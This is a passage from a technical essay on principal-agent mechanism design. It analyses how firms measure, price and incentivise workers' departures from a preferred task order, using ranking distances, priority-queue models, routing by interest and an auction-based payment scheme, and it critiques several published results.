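| [1,2,4,3], last two swapped | 2 | 1 | $1 |
| B: [2,1,3,4], first two swapped | 2 | 1 | $4 |
| A: [2,1,4,3] | 4 | 2 | $5 |
| E: [3,4,1,2] | 8 | 4 | $18 |
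| D: [4,2,3,1] | 6 | 5 | $21 |
| C: [4,3,2,1] | 8 | 6 | $23 |

Here tau picks the right worker out of D and E, but it won't always. With weights of 10, 9, 2 and 1, D's order would cost $65 in total and E's $70, so the footrule would pick the right worker instead.

Both measures give the swaps in the first two rows the same score, although one costs the firm four times as much as the other. This is a problem for the model of Dobakhshari and colleagues, in which the principal's profit depends only on the realised misalignment, γ. If A agrees to give way on one pair of emails, γ is 2 whichever pair he chooses, so a payment based on γ gives him no reason to choose the first pair, which matters more to the firm.

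### Giving some mistakes more weight

Designers of search engines have the same problem, because a mistake at the top of a page of results matters more than one at the bottom. Kumar and Vassilvitskii therefore added weights to both measures. The weights can depend on which item moves, the position where the change happens, or which pair changes places. The order hardly matters between two near-duplicate search results, or between two emails about the same fault.

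Position weights are convenient because the firm needn't know anything about the individual tasks, but they can exaggerate how much mistakes near the top matter. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, give an example with four positions weighted 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Swapping the first two items gives a weighted footrule of 1/2, and swapping the last two gives 1/32. The first mistake counts 16 times as much as the second, though at the support desk it does only four times as much harm. *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (2012) points out another problem: under Kumar and Vassilvitskii's version, the complete reverse of an order isn't always furthest from it. An auction based on that version could prefer C, who disagrees with the firm about everything, to somebody who agrees with it about a few things.

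Weighting the tasks doesn't quite work either. Kumar and Vassilvitskii multiply the weights of the two items in each reversed pair, which gives 8×4 = 32 for the first swap and 2×1 = 2 for the last, so the ratio is again 16. They chose this form to keep the weighted footrule and the weighted tau within a factor of two of each other, and had no reason to match anyone's cost of delay. A simpler footrule, from *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018), multiplies the number of places each item moves by its weight. This gives 8 + 4 = 12 and 2 + 1 = 3. Their ratio of 4 is correct, but only by coincidence. If the first two emails had weights of 8 and 7, the distance would be 15 for a swap that costs the firm $1.

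Weights on pairs do solve the problem. Kendall's tau counts 1 for each pair in the wrong order, and the weighted version counts what the firm loses by having that pair in the wrong order. This loss is wᵢpⱼ − wⱼpᵢ by the argument for Smith's rule, where i is the task that should come first. For one-hour tasks, it is the difference between the weights. D reverses every pair except the invoice and the bug report, so his weighted distance is 4 + 6 + 7 + 3 + 1 = 21, the extra cost in the table. The distance equals the extra cost for every order, because two tasks affect each other's delay only through which comes first.

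A firm that knows its weights and durations can therefore value any order in dollars. A firm that doesn't may still know which mistakes it can't accept. Chen and Jagadish propose a "priority distance" for such cases. The user gives each requirement a penalty, and the distance is the largest penalty among the requirements that the new order breaks. Their example is a ranking of applicants in which the top ten get admission and the top three also get scholarships. Swapping the first two applicants changes neither who is admitted nor who gets a scholarship, so the distance is zero. The support desk could set a very large penalty for not answering the outage first and a small one for leaving the bug report until last.

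### What a departure costs the worker

The firm also needs to know a worker's cost of departing from his preferred order. The natural measure is the distance between that order, Y, and the order he actually follows, Z. In their 2017 version, Dobakhshari and colleagues start from this distance but write the compliance cost as a function of θ and γ, which are both distances from the firm's order, X. They present this as only a change of notation. In the 2019 version, they state it as an explicit assumption. In the case where they can prove that their mechanism is socially optimal, the cost is θ − γ, the amount by which the worker has moved towards the firm's order.

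But a worker can move a long way without getting much closer. Suppose A, who prefers [2,1,4,3], ends up following [1,3,2,4]:

| Email | Wanted position | A's preferred position | Realised position | Places moved | θ − γ for this email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invoice | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Bug report | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suggestion | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 2 |

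The formula gives 2, but the footrule distance between Y and Z is 6. The invoice and the bug report account for the difference. A wanted the invoice first, the firm wanted it second, and he did it third. His preferred position and his actual one are each one place from the firm's, on opposite sides, so the formula counts the move as zero.

The *triangle inequality* shows when this happens. The distance from X to Y is at most the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y, or θ ≤ γ + d(Y,Z), so d(Y,Z) ≥ θ − γ. This means θ − γ can understate how far the worker has moved but never overstate it. It is exact when every task's realised position lies between its wanted and preferred positions or coincides with one of them. For A, only four orders meet this condition: the firm's, his own, and the two in which he gives way on one pair. The model assumes only that he won't end up further from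 the firm's order than he started, which leaves him 11 orders to choose from.

In defence of the formula, A has no good reason to choose [1,3,2,4], because it puts the bug report before the invoice, which neither he nor the firm wants. If the firm pays him only for reducing γ to 2, he will choose the least unpleasant way to do it, which is to give way on one pair, and this does cost him 2. So perhaps we should read θ − γ as the lowest cost of reaching a given γ.

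This reading works for A but not for C, who prefers [4,3,2,1] and has a θ of 8. Suppose he has to bring γ down to 4. The formula gives a cost of 4, but every order that is 4 away from the firm's, such as [1,4,2,3], is at least 6 away from his own. The proof that the mechanism is socially optimal therefore doesn't cover him if his cost is the footrule distance he moves.

Kendall's tau doesn't have this problem. A worker can get from his own order to the firm's by swapping neighbouring tasks, one pair at a time, without reversing any pair on which the two orders already agree. Each swap takes him one step further from his own order and one step closer to the firm's. He can stop after any swap, so for every γ up to θ there is an order exactly γ from the firm's and θ − γ from his own. If the firm measures all three distances by tau, the formula is right for any worker who moves no further from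 his own order than he must.

### Why the size of a step matters

The 2017 paper briefly remarks that priorities are metric rather than ordinal data. Ordinal data show only which of two things comes first, while in metric data the differences between the numbers also mean something. The footrule needs metric data because it subtracts one position from another and adds up the results. It makes sense as a penalty only if moving an email from first to second place is as unpleasant as moving it from third to fourth, and moving it two places is twice as unpleasant as moving it one. Tau doesn't subtract positions, but it counts reversed pairs and so treats each one as equally bad.

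A list such as [2,1,4,3] doesn't show how strongly a worker prefers one task to the next. For the worker whose preferences the firm estimated from its logs, the invoice and the outage scored 0.1 apart, while the suggestion and the bug report scored 3.5 apart. If these scores reflect how much he minds, doing the bug report before the suggestion would bother him 35 times as much as doing the outage before the invoice, although the footrule distance is 2 for either swap.

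The firm could account for the strength of a worker's preferences by weighting each pair of tasks by the difference between his scores for them, just as it can weight pairs by its own costs of delay. But then he would have to report his scores as well as his order, and would have more to lie about. It would be simpler to let workers bid in money, which requires no measure of distance.

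## Estimating what a misordered queue costs, and routing tasks to suit

The four emails at the support desk had all arrived before the worker started. In a real inbox, more arrive while he works, and he can keep putting off an email he dislikes as new ones come in. Sharma and colleagues work out what a worker's preferences cost the firm in that case.

### The queue

Their model divides time into short slots. On average λ emails arrive per slot, and in each slot the worker has a probability μ of finishing the email in front of him. He ranks the emails by a score Z, which mixes each one's importance to the firm, X, with its interest to him, Y. (Here these letters stand for the scores of a single email, not for whole orders, and a higher score means that someone wants it done sooner.)

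The queue is *preemptive-resume*, so a worker who breaks off for a higher-scoring email later resumes the old one where he stopped. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, describes the lower-priority customers in such a queue as "invisible" to the higher ones. An email with score z therefore waits only for higher-scoring ones. If λ_z of those arrive per slot, its expected time from arrival to completion is (2μ − 2μλ_z + λ_z²) / 2(μ − λ_z)² slots.

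Sharma and colleagues draw their graphs for λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.6. With those values, the highest-priority email takes 1.7 slots on average and the lowest-priority email takes 11. The average over all emails is 4 slots whatever order the worker follows, so his preferences only affect which emails wait longer.

The firm's cost is E[XD], the average across emails of X times D, where X is an email's importance and D is the number of slots it spends in the system. X has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so it is negative for emails of below-average importance. The cost is zero if the worker ignores importance, negative if important emails leave faster than the rest, and positive if they leave more slowly. For the values above, it is about −2.15 under the firm's own order and +2.15 under the exact reverse.

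Ranking by importance alone is right here because every email takes equally long on average. When average times differ, the worker can use the *cμ rule*, which is Smith's rule applied to a queue with new arrivals. It picks the task with the highest cost of delay multiplied by the rate at which the worker can finish it. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) cites a proof that no other priority rule does better.

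### From preferences to cost

Two numbers describe the worker. The correlation ρ between X and Y measures how closely his interests match the firm's, from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (identical). The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about the firm's interests when he ranks his emails. His score Z is aX + (1 − a)Y, divided by its standard deviation.

The cost then follows in three steps:

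1. Two emails with the same score wait equally long on average, even if one matters more to the firm. So E[XD] is the average, over all scores, of the expected importance at that score times the expected delay at that score.
2. Sharma and colleagues assume that X and Y are jointly normal. The expected importance of an email with score Z is then rZ, where r is the correlation between X and Z.
3. The cost is therefore r times the average of Z multiplied by the expected delay at Z. This average depends only on λ and μ. It is the cost with a perfectly aligned worker, or −2.15 in the example.

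The covariance of X with aX + (1 − a)Y is a + ρ(1 − a), so

r = (a + ρ(1 − a)) / √(a² + (1 − a)² + 2ρa(1 − a)).

Everything about the worker's taste enters through r. If it is 0.9, the firm gets 90% of what a perfect order would gain it over a worker who ignores importance. For a worker with a = 0.7:

| Correlation of interests, ρ | r |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.904 |
| 0 | 0.919 |
| 0.5 | 0.956 |
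| 1 | 1 |

So a worker whose interests are exactly opposed to the firm's serves it perfectly, and better than one who mostly agrees with it. The worker who serves the firm worst at this weight has a ρ of about −0.43.

### Why an opposed worker can do better

Agent C would do the emails in the reverse of the firm's order. Suppose he and a new worker, F, both give the firm's interests a weight of 0.6, but F partly agrees with the firm (the correlation is 0.4).

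| Email | Importance | C's interest | C's score | F's interest | F's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Invoice | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Bug report | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Suggestion | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.4 |

C follows the firm's order exactly. His dislike of important emails brings their scores closer together, but it can't change their order as long as his weight is above 0.5. At 0.5 all his scores would be equal, and below that he would follow the exact reverse of the firm's order. F's tastes have little to do with importance, so they change the order, and he does the bug report before the invoice.

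Sharma and colleagues conclude that discipline can override misalignment. But this requires exact opposition. With a weight of 0.51, r is 1 for a worker at ρ = −1 and 0.31 for one at ρ = −0.9.

It also has to be in proportion. Suppose C still ranks the emails the same way but dreads the outage so much that his interest in it is −6. The outage's score is now 0.6×4 − 0.4×6 = 0, so it goes last. This can't happen in the model, where a correlation of −1 forces Y to equal −X. In practice it seems quite likely, since the emails people most avoid are often the big ones.

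The step from score to expected importance depends on the normal distribution too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about optimizing an imperfect measure of value, has an example that also works for an inbox. Let the worker's score be the email's importance plus an error. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for emails within one standard deviation of average importance, and is zero for all the others. It averages out to zero at every level of importance, and yet the emails with the very highest scores are nearly all middling ones with a large error in their favour. In the normal model, expected importance rises without limit as the score rises. Here it never gets above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the middling emails closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, so the limit is 1.)

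A more basic reason to be careful about hiring C is that the model ignores how hard the order is for him to follow. He has to reverse every pair of emails, so his compliance cost, as Dobakhshari and colleagues use the term, is the highest of anyone's. C looks like a bargain if, as Sharma and colleagues assume, the same incentive buys the same weight from every worker.

### Whether better alignment calls for less pay

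Suppose the firm can pay a worker an incentive to raise his weight a, and it chooses the amount that leaves it best off after counting the cost of misordered emails. By Proposition 1 in the paper, the best incentive never rises as ρ rises, whatever increasing function links the payment to the weight. This fits Besley and Ghatak's argument, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, that an organization whose staff share its mission has less need of strong incentives.

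The proposition is false for workers whose interests are opposed to the firm's. Say each dollar buys 0.01 of weight, starting from zero, and raising r from 0 to 1 is worth $100 to the firm. The best payments are then:

| ρ | Best payment | r it buys |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | just over $50 | 1 |
| −0.9 | $67 | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | $70 | 0.90 |
| 0 | $62 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | nothing | 0.50 |
| 1 | nothing | 1 |

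At ρ = −1, any weight above 0.5 gives a perfect order, so the firm has no reason to pay for more weight. At ρ = −0.9, paying $51 gives an r of only 0.31, while paying $70 gives 0.96, so it is worth paying more for the better-aligned worker.

The proof in the paper's appendix correctly finds that the best weight at ρ = −1 is just above one half. It then relies on the claim that the cost falls as ρ rises for every weight above one half. This contradicts the paper's main surprising result, that the cost at these weights first rises with ρ and only later falls. No other assumption in the appendix reconciles the two. Even if the cost did always fall with ρ, the proposition wouldn't follow, because the best payment depends on how much another dollar would improve the order rather than on how good the order already is.

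A narrower version does hold. For workers whose interests are unrelated to the firm's or agree with them, the best incentive never rises with alignment, whatever the link between payment and weight. The derivative of r with respect to a is (1 − ρ²)(1 − a)/s³, where s is the square root in the formula for r. As ρ rises from zero, 1 − ρ² shrinks and s grows, so extra weight improves the order less when the worker is better aligned. When ρ is below zero, 1 − ρ² grows with ρ instead, and the best incentive can rise or fall with alignment.

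### When interest changes the speed

A worker may follow the firm's order and still be slow with the emails that bore him. In this version of the model, X and Y are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so all costs are now positive. The worker's chance of finishing an email in a given slot is 0.2 + ln(1 + Y). On average, the dullest email takes him 5 slots and the most interesting one takes 1.1.

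Across all emails he averages 2 slots each, the same as a steady worker who has a 50% chance of finishing any email in each slot, but his times vary more. The steady worker's variance is 2. Sharma and colleagues give 3.35 for the uneven worker, though their formula yields about 3.56. One very slow email delays everything ranked below it, so more variance means longer waits at the same average speed. By the paper's cost formulas, the uneven worker costs the firm 3% more than the steady one when 0.2 emails arrive per slot, and 8% more when 0.4 do.

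Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that people are less efficient than machines with the same average speed. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the worker has to order tasks by importance alone. When his speed varies between tasks, he should order them by importance times speed, according to the cμ rule. If two emails matter equally, he should start with the one he likes, since he will finish it sooner. Some of what a manager would call cherry-picking therefore reduces the firm's cost.

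### Routing without knowing who likes what

With two workers, the firm can also choose who gets each email. Suppose each worker follows only his own interests, and the firm knows how these correlate with importance but not how much a particular email interests either worker. Sharma and colleagues argue that the total cost then depends only on the share of emails each worker gets, not on which ones. The firm can therefore choose the shares that minimise the total cost and still favour the more important emails. It sends each email above some level of importance to the worker who would get to it sooner, and uses the less important ones to fill up the shares. Sharma and colleagues call this a threshold policy.

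The total cost depends on which emails go to which worker. Suppose neither worker's interests are related to an email's importance, and each worker gets half the emails. Emails spend 2 hours with the faster worker and 4 with the slower one. Half the emails have an importance of 3 and half an importance of 1. If the firm assigns them at random, the average cost is the average importance times the average time, or 2×3 = 6. If the more important emails go to the faster worker, it is (3×2 + 1×4)/2 = 5, and if they go to the slower one, it is 7.

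The proof wrongly treats an email's destination as independent of its importance, although the policy routes by importance. Sending important emails where they will wait less is still sensible, and in this example it also lowers the total cost. Routing is harder when workers' interests do correlate with importance. A well-aligned worker gets important emails done quickly by letting the others wait. If the firm gives him only important emails, they have to wait for each other, and the delays the firm expected when it chose the policy are no longer accurate.

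### Routing by interest

The gains are larger if the firm can see how much each worker likes each email and sends it to the one who likes it more. Here both workers again follow the firm's order, and only their speed depends on interest. The table compares several cases, with 0.4 emails per slot going to each worker. The rates, variances and costs follow from the paper's formulas.

| Workers' interests and what the firm knows | Emails finished per slot of work | Variance of time per email | Cost |
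|---|---|---|---|
| Steady workers, no effect of interest | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Interests vary, firm assigns at random | 0.50 | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Exactly opposite, firm sees only strong likes and dislikes | 0.59 | 1.83 | 1.49 |
| Unrelated, firm sees them | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Correlation of −0.4, firm sees them | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Correlation of −0.8, firm sees them | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
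| Exactly opposite, firm sees them | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that diverse interests help a principal who can identify them and harm one who can't. The second and last rows support this. When one worker's dull email is always the other's favourite, a firm that knows this can cut its cost by more than half compared with steady workers, while a firm that assigns emails at random has a higher cost than with steady workers.

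But the paper greatly understates how useful partial diversity is. For correlations of −0.8, −0.4 and 0, it gives rates of 0.68, 0.59 and 0.53 and variances of 2.48, 2.73 and 2.99, which don't follow from the distribution of interests in its own appendix. It also wrongly equates unrelated interests with a firm that knows nothing and assigns emails at random. Even when two workers' tastes are unrelated, one of them usually likes a given email more than the other does, and the firm can send it to him. On the corrected figures, unrelated interests already provide most of the gain, so the firm doesn't need to look for workers with opposite interests.

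It doesn't need much information either. In the third row, it can identify a worker's interest only when that interest is in the top or bottom tenth, and it assigns the other 80% of emails at random. This still achieves more than half of the gain from perfect information. Much of the benefit comes from keeping people away from the emails that interest them least. An email in a worker's bottom tenth takes him 4.1 slots on average, but takes his counterpart 1.15.

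Adding more workers with different interests lowers the cost further. In the limit, each email immediately goes to someone who likes it as much as anyone could, and the cost falls to 0.56 regardless of how many emails arrive.

### Where routing by interest goes wrong

These examples are symmetrical, so each worker gets half the emails. If one worker is keener on everything, sending each task to whoever likes it best can backfire. *Value-Based Routing and Preference-Based Routing in Customer Contact Centers* (Sisselman and Whitt, 2005) gives an example with 2,000 agents who speak one language and 2,000 who speak two. A call handled by the first group is worth 9 in the main language and 1 in the other. A call handled by the bilingual group is worth 10 and 9 respectively. In the time an average call takes, 1,800 calls arrive in each language.

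Under the greedy rule, every call goes to a bilingual agent if one is free. The bilingual agents fill up with calls in both languages, so 800 second-language callers reach an agent who can hardly help them, and the total value is 27,000. If the bilingual agents take only second-language calls and the other agents take the main-language calls, the total is 32,400. A bilingual agent adds one extra point on a main-language call, but eight points are lost when that agent is then too busy to take a second-language call.

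Sisselman and Whitt therefore consider all the agents together and assign each one a main and a secondary type of call, to maximize total value while keeping enough staff for every type. The values can reflect what the agents like as well as what they are good at. Sisselman and Whitt hoped that routing by preference would reduce absence and staff turnover, but left demonstrating this to later work.

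A firm that predicts interest or importance from past data also has to allow for errors in its predictions. Lee and colleagues study this for social media posts waiting for human review, where a classifier predicts each post's type. Their rule uses the prediction and the classifier's known error rates to estimate the likely cost of delaying a post, whereas the obvious rule treats the prediction as correct. Like an earlier study they cite, they also find that a more accurate classifier doesn't always lower the cost of delay, since some mistakes hold up the queue more than others. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* shows that when a firm knows only the probability that a customer belongs to the more urgent of two types, serving customers in order of that probability works better than sorting them into any fixed number of priority classes.

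If the firm instead asks its workers what interests them, they may not tell the truth. A worker who says he likes fixing outages will be given more of them, and in this model he gets nothing extra for fixing them faster. He would do better to seem uninterested in every task, unless the firm pays him in a way that makes honesty worthwhile, for instance through an auction for individual tasks.

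## Selecting one agent by auction and paying for the order achieved

Dobakhshari and colleagues start with tasks that must all go to one agent. At the support desk, this means that one worker answers all four emails. Things happen in this order:

1. The firm announces how it will choose a worker and how it will pay him. It can't change these rules later.
2. Each worker reports how far his preferred order is from the firm's. The true distance is θ, and his report, θ′, may be false.
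3. The firm picks one worker.
4. He does the tasks in whatever order he likes, at a distance γ from the firm's, and bears the compliance cost h(θ, γ).
5. The firm sees γ and pays him P. The other workers get nothing.

The worker gets P − h and the firm gets S(γ) − P, so welfare is S(γ) − h(θ, γ). These payoffs don't include the effort of answering the emails, so P is easiest to think of as a bonus on top of a normal wage.

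Reaching a given γ costs a worker more if he starts further away. As before, S falls as γ rises, and no worker ends up further from the firm's order than he started (γ ≤ θ). Dobakhshari and colleagues exclude malicious agents, who might move further away to spite the firm. Finally, the winner never ends up further away than he *reported* (γ ≤ θ′). The firm sees both numbers and enforces this limit by threatening an arbitrarily large penalty. An honest worker never incurs the penalty, because his report equals θ and his γ never exceeds θ.

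Another assumption, built into the notation, is that every worker has the same cost function h and the firm knows it. Workers differ only in how far away they start.

### Simple schemes that fail

Suppose each unit of distance costs a worker $1. Following the firm's order exactly would then cost A $4, B $2 and C $8.

The firm could run an ordinary tender. It would insist on its own order, give the job to the worker who reports the lowest misalignment, and pay him $1 for each unit he reported. If B is honest, he gets $2 for compliance that costs him $2. If he reports 3 while A reports 4, he still wins and makes $1. (Moves forward and backward cancel out, so footrule distances are always even and no real order is 3 away from the firm's, but workers may report any number.) B will therefore exaggerate, by an amount that depends on what he expects A to report. If he expects A to report 6, he may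 report 5 and lose to A's honest 4. Compliance then costs $4, when B could have done the job for $2.

The firm could instead pay on the reports alone and leave the order to the winner. Suppose the reports entitle B to $4, which he receives whatever he does once he has the job. The firm's order would cost him $2 and his own costs nothing, so he follows his own. This scheme gives the worker no reason to follow the firm's order, which is a stronger objection than the one Dobakhshari and colleagues raise, that it doesn't guarantee the best order.

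A firm that wants to reward effort might pay for the distance a worker claims to have moved, θ′ − γ. Suppose A is the only worker available. He answers the emails in his own order, so γ is 4, but says he would have preferred C's order, which is 8 away. The firm pays him $4 for a move he never made. A high report may lose the job, so competition limits this kind of lie but doesn't prevent it. B can report 3, follow his own order and collect $1.

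The firm could ignore reports and pay only for the order it sees, using the payment K − γ for some fixed K. A worker who takes the job then earns (K − γ) − (θ − γ) = K − θ. Nobody can gain by lying, since nobody reports anything, but the firm has to choose K without knowing anyone's θ. If K is 1, nobody wants the job, and if K is 10, all three workers want it and the firm can't tell them apart. The mechanism of Dobakhshari and colleagues keeps this form of payment, at least when costs are linear, and uses an auction to set K.

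### The rule

The worker with the lowest reported misalignment wins. His pay depends on γ and on the runner-up bid, θ̄, which is the lowest report from anyone else. It has to meet two conditions:

- If θ ≥ θ̄, then P(θ̄, γ) ≤ h(θ, γ) for every γ.
- If θ < θ̄, then P(θ̄, γ) > h(θ, γ) for at least one γ.

A worker can make a profit from the job by following at least one order if he is really closer to the firm's order than the runner-up bid is; otherwise, he can't make a profit whatever order he follows.

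A simple way to meet both conditions is to pay the winner what his realised order would have cost someone who started at the runner-up bid, P = h(θ̄, γ). The cost rises with the starting distance, so this payment exceeds the winner's own cost if θ is below θ̄ and does not exceed it otherwise. For example, if the cost is θ − γ, the payment is θ̄ − γ.

Honesty is a worker's best policy. With the other workers' reports held fixed, he can't affect θ̄, because it comes from those reports. His own report determines only whether he wins and how far from the firm's order he can end up without a penalty.

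1. *He is further away than the runner-up bid (θ > θ̄).* If he is honest, he loses and earns 0. He can win only by reporting less than θ̄. By the first condition, his pay then never exceeds his cost, so he earns 0 at best.
2. *He is closer (θ < θ̄).* If he is honest, he wins. By the second condition, some order pays him more than it costs, so he makes a profit. A lower report would leave his pay for each order unchanged and tighten the limit on γ. A higher report that still wins would loosen the limit, which is of no use to him because he never goes beyond θ anyway. A report above θ̄ would lose him the job.
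3. *He is exactly level (θ = θ̄).* By the first condition, winning can't earn him more than the 0 he gets by losing.

An honest worker earns 0 in the first case and a profit in the second, so he never loses by taking part. According to the published proof, a tie counts as a win and the winner still earns at least 0, but the two conditions don't guarantee that for a tie. Suppose the firm pays θ̄ − γ − 1. Both conditions hold, because real distances are even and a worker who is closer than the runner-up is closer by at least 2. But if two honest workers tie at 4, the one who gets the job loses $1. If the firm pays h(θ̄, γ) instead, a tied winner earns exactly 0.

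In their 2017 version, Dobakhshari and colleagues call honesty only *weakly* dominant, meaning that some lies do as well as the truth. With a linear cost, for example, B earns the same from any report below A's. The auction also gives B a reason to be honest about how far his preferred order is from the firm's, but no reason to reveal the order itself. He prefers [2,1,3,4], but he loses nothing by naming [1,2,4,3], which is also 2 away from the firm's order.

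### Agents A, B and C with a linear cost

Let the cost be θ − γ and the payment θ̄ − γ, in dollars, and let the finished work be worth S = 20 − 3γ to the firm. A, B and C honestly report 4, 2 and 8. B wins, and the runner-up bid is 4. He has two sensible choices:

| B follows | γ | His pay | His cost | B keeps | Value to the firm | The firm keeps | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the firm's order | 0 | $4 | $2 | $2 | $20 | $16 | $18 |
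| his own order | 2 | $2 | $0 | $2 | $14 | $12 | $14 |

He earns $2 either way. In general, the winner earns (θ̄ − γ) − (θ − γ) = θ̄ − θ, which does not depend on γ.

Suppose A bids 1 to win the job. The runner-up bid is now B's 2, so A's pay is 2 − γ. To stay within the limit set by his report, he has to follow the firm's order exactly. He is paid $2 for doing so, but it costs him $4, so he loses $2. C would lose $6 by doing the same.

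The auction also selects the worker who produces the highest welfare. If A or C followed the firm's order, welfare would be $16 or $12 instead of $18. In general, the closest worker does at least as well as a more distant worker, whatever order the distant worker follows. If the closest worker has to move from his own order to get equally near the firm's, he can do so at a lower cost. If his own order is already at least as near, he can follow it at no cost, and the firm is at least as well off.

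All this assumes that workers have the same cost per unit of distance. Suppose instead that each unit costs A 30 cents and B $1. An honest bid of 4 from A still loses. If he lies and bids 1, he wins, gets $2 for compliance that costs him $1.20, and gains 80 cents. His lie also raises welfare to $18.80, because he is the cheaper worker. The auction ranks workers by distance, which is the right ranking only if workers with shorter distances also have lower total costs.

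The firm might also lose money. In the 2017 version, Dobakhshari and colleagues require that nobody, including the principal, lose by taking part, but they prove this only for the agents. The later version leaves the principal out of this requirement. If A stays away, the runner-up bid is C's 8, and B gets $8 for following the firm's order. A firm that values the finished work at $6 would lose $2, although the job would create $4 of welfare.

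### Does the firm need the penalty?

If cost is linear and pay can be negative, the penalty for exceeding one's report is unnecessary. If A wins with a bid of 1 and then follows his own order, his pay under the formula is 2 − 4 = −2. He therefore owes the firm $2, the same amount he would have lost by complying.

Employers usually can't charge a worker for answering emails in the wrong order. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, note that contract models normally require payments to be non-negative, partly because this rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions. If the worst the firm can do is withhold the bonus, A can bid 1, win, follow his own order and earn 0. He would also have earned 0 by bidding honestly and losing, so he is indifferent between lying and bidding honestly. The same is true of C, whose order would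 be worth 20 − 24 = −$4 to the firm.

A large fine would again give workers a reason not to lie, but it also puts honest workers at risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a customer's phone call forces B to change his plans and leaves him further from the firm's order than he reported. If the fine is $1,000, he would pay $10 on average for a job that earns him $2, so he would be better off staying out of the auction.

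### The winner who doesn't care

Dobakhshari and colleagues claim that with a linear cost their mechanism is both truthful and socially optimal, a result they call surprising. They have shown that the auction picks the right worker. To show that he also follows the right order, they point out that his earnings don't depend on γ. They say he is therefore indifferent, and they infer from his indifference that he chooses the socially optimal order.

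That doesn't follow. B earns $2 whether he follows the firm's order or his own, so the mechanism doesn't make him choose the firm's. If he follows his own, welfare is $14 instead of $18. The firm bears the whole loss, keeping $12 instead of $16 after paying him $2 to do the emails in the order he would have used anyway.

The proof must also assume that an indifferent worker does what the firm would like best. The firm's favourite order is then also the best one for welfare. The firm keeps S(γ) + γ − θ̄ and welfare is S(γ) + γ − θ, which differ only by a constant, so the same γ maximises both.

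Contract theorists usually assume that an agent who is indifferent between actions picks the one the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues do the same, because a small change in the contract would make the agent strictly prefer that action. In their running example, the agent can make an effort that costs 1 and gives an even chance of the best outcome, or one that costs 2 and gives a chance of 5/6. The optimal contract pays him 3 for the best outcome, which leaves him with 0.5 on average whichever he chooses. If the principal pays 3.01 instead, he strictly prefers the harder work, and she pays less than 0.01 more on average, so the assumption makes little difference there. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) likewise concludes that tie-breaking is generally unimportant when the principal doesn't know everything the agent could do.

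The support desk could make a similar change by docking $1.01 for each unit of distance instead of $1, so that B's pay is 4 − 1.01γ. He would then earn $2 by complying and $1.98 by following his own order, so he would prefer to comply. The two payment conditions still hold, and the firm pays no more than before if he complies.

But the extra cent works only because the firm knows which order to reward. Suppose the work is worth 20 − γ/2, so that the order matters less. Welfare is then $18 if B complies and $19 if he works in the order he prefers, so the extra cent now rewards the worse order. To get the best order in both cases, the firm has to base the payment on what each order is worth to it.

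The nudge also has to be bigger than any costs the model leaves out. If B would pay 10 cents to avoid the bother of looking up the firm's order, then under the original rule he earns $1.90 by complying and $2 by not complying. He therefore doesn't comply, and the firm loses $4. The extra two cents in the amended rule would not change his mind. The same thing happens if the firm underestimates his costs. If each unit costs him $1.05 rather than $1, he again earns $1.90 by complying. If each costs him 95 cents, he earns $2.10 by complying, so he does.

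B might comply out of goodwill. In experiments where people can raise someone else's payoff at no cost to themselves, most choose the highest amount on offer, though a substantial share prefer an equal split. So an indifferent worker may well do what the firm wants, but that is a weak basis for a theorem. If goodwill is strong enough to overcome real costs, it should be part of the worker's cost function from the start.

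Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, make the opposite assumption about ties. The agent may choose any action that brings him within a small amount δ of his best payoff, and he picks whichever of these is worst for the principal. She can protect herself by shifting the payments toward her own rewards. With rewards and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, she loses at most 2√δ − δ by doing so, which is about 0.02 when δ is 0.0001 and shrinks to zero as δ does. The payment θ̄ − γ offers no such protection. Every order that B might follow is already exactly optimal for him, so in the worst case the firm loses the full $4 however small δ is.

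The problem is that when B fails to comply, his pay falls only by the amount he saves, so he has no clear reason to comply. A mechanism can combine an auction with a later choice by the winner and still avoid this. In the model of Bollini and colleagues, a contractor also decides whether to make an effort after he has won. Each contractor has a *critical value*, the cost of his effort divided by his chance of success, which is the lowest payment for success that makes trying worthwhile. Suppose effort costs the winner $20 and succeeds half the time, so his critical value is $40, and the runner-up's is $60. If the firm pays the winner $60 for success, he has a clear reason to try, because he expects to make $10 by trying and gives up all of his pay if he doesn't.

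*Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also combines an auction with a reward for what the winner delivers. Its main example is a website that sells advertising space and rewards the winning advertiser for the quality of the ad. As the number of bidders grows, the best reward for each unit of quality approaches the benefit the website gets from it. At the support desk, that would mean $3 for each unit of distance rather than $1. The result doesn't carry over directly, because the paper's bidders put in the effort before an auction they may lose. Still, it suggests that θ̄ − γ has the wrong slope, because each unit of distance should change B's pay by what it costs the firm, not by what it costs him.

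### When the cost isn't linear

Dobakhshari and colleagues claim social optimality only for linear costs and say that agents might follow a suboptimal order when costs are nonlinear. This can happen even with ordinary cost functions.

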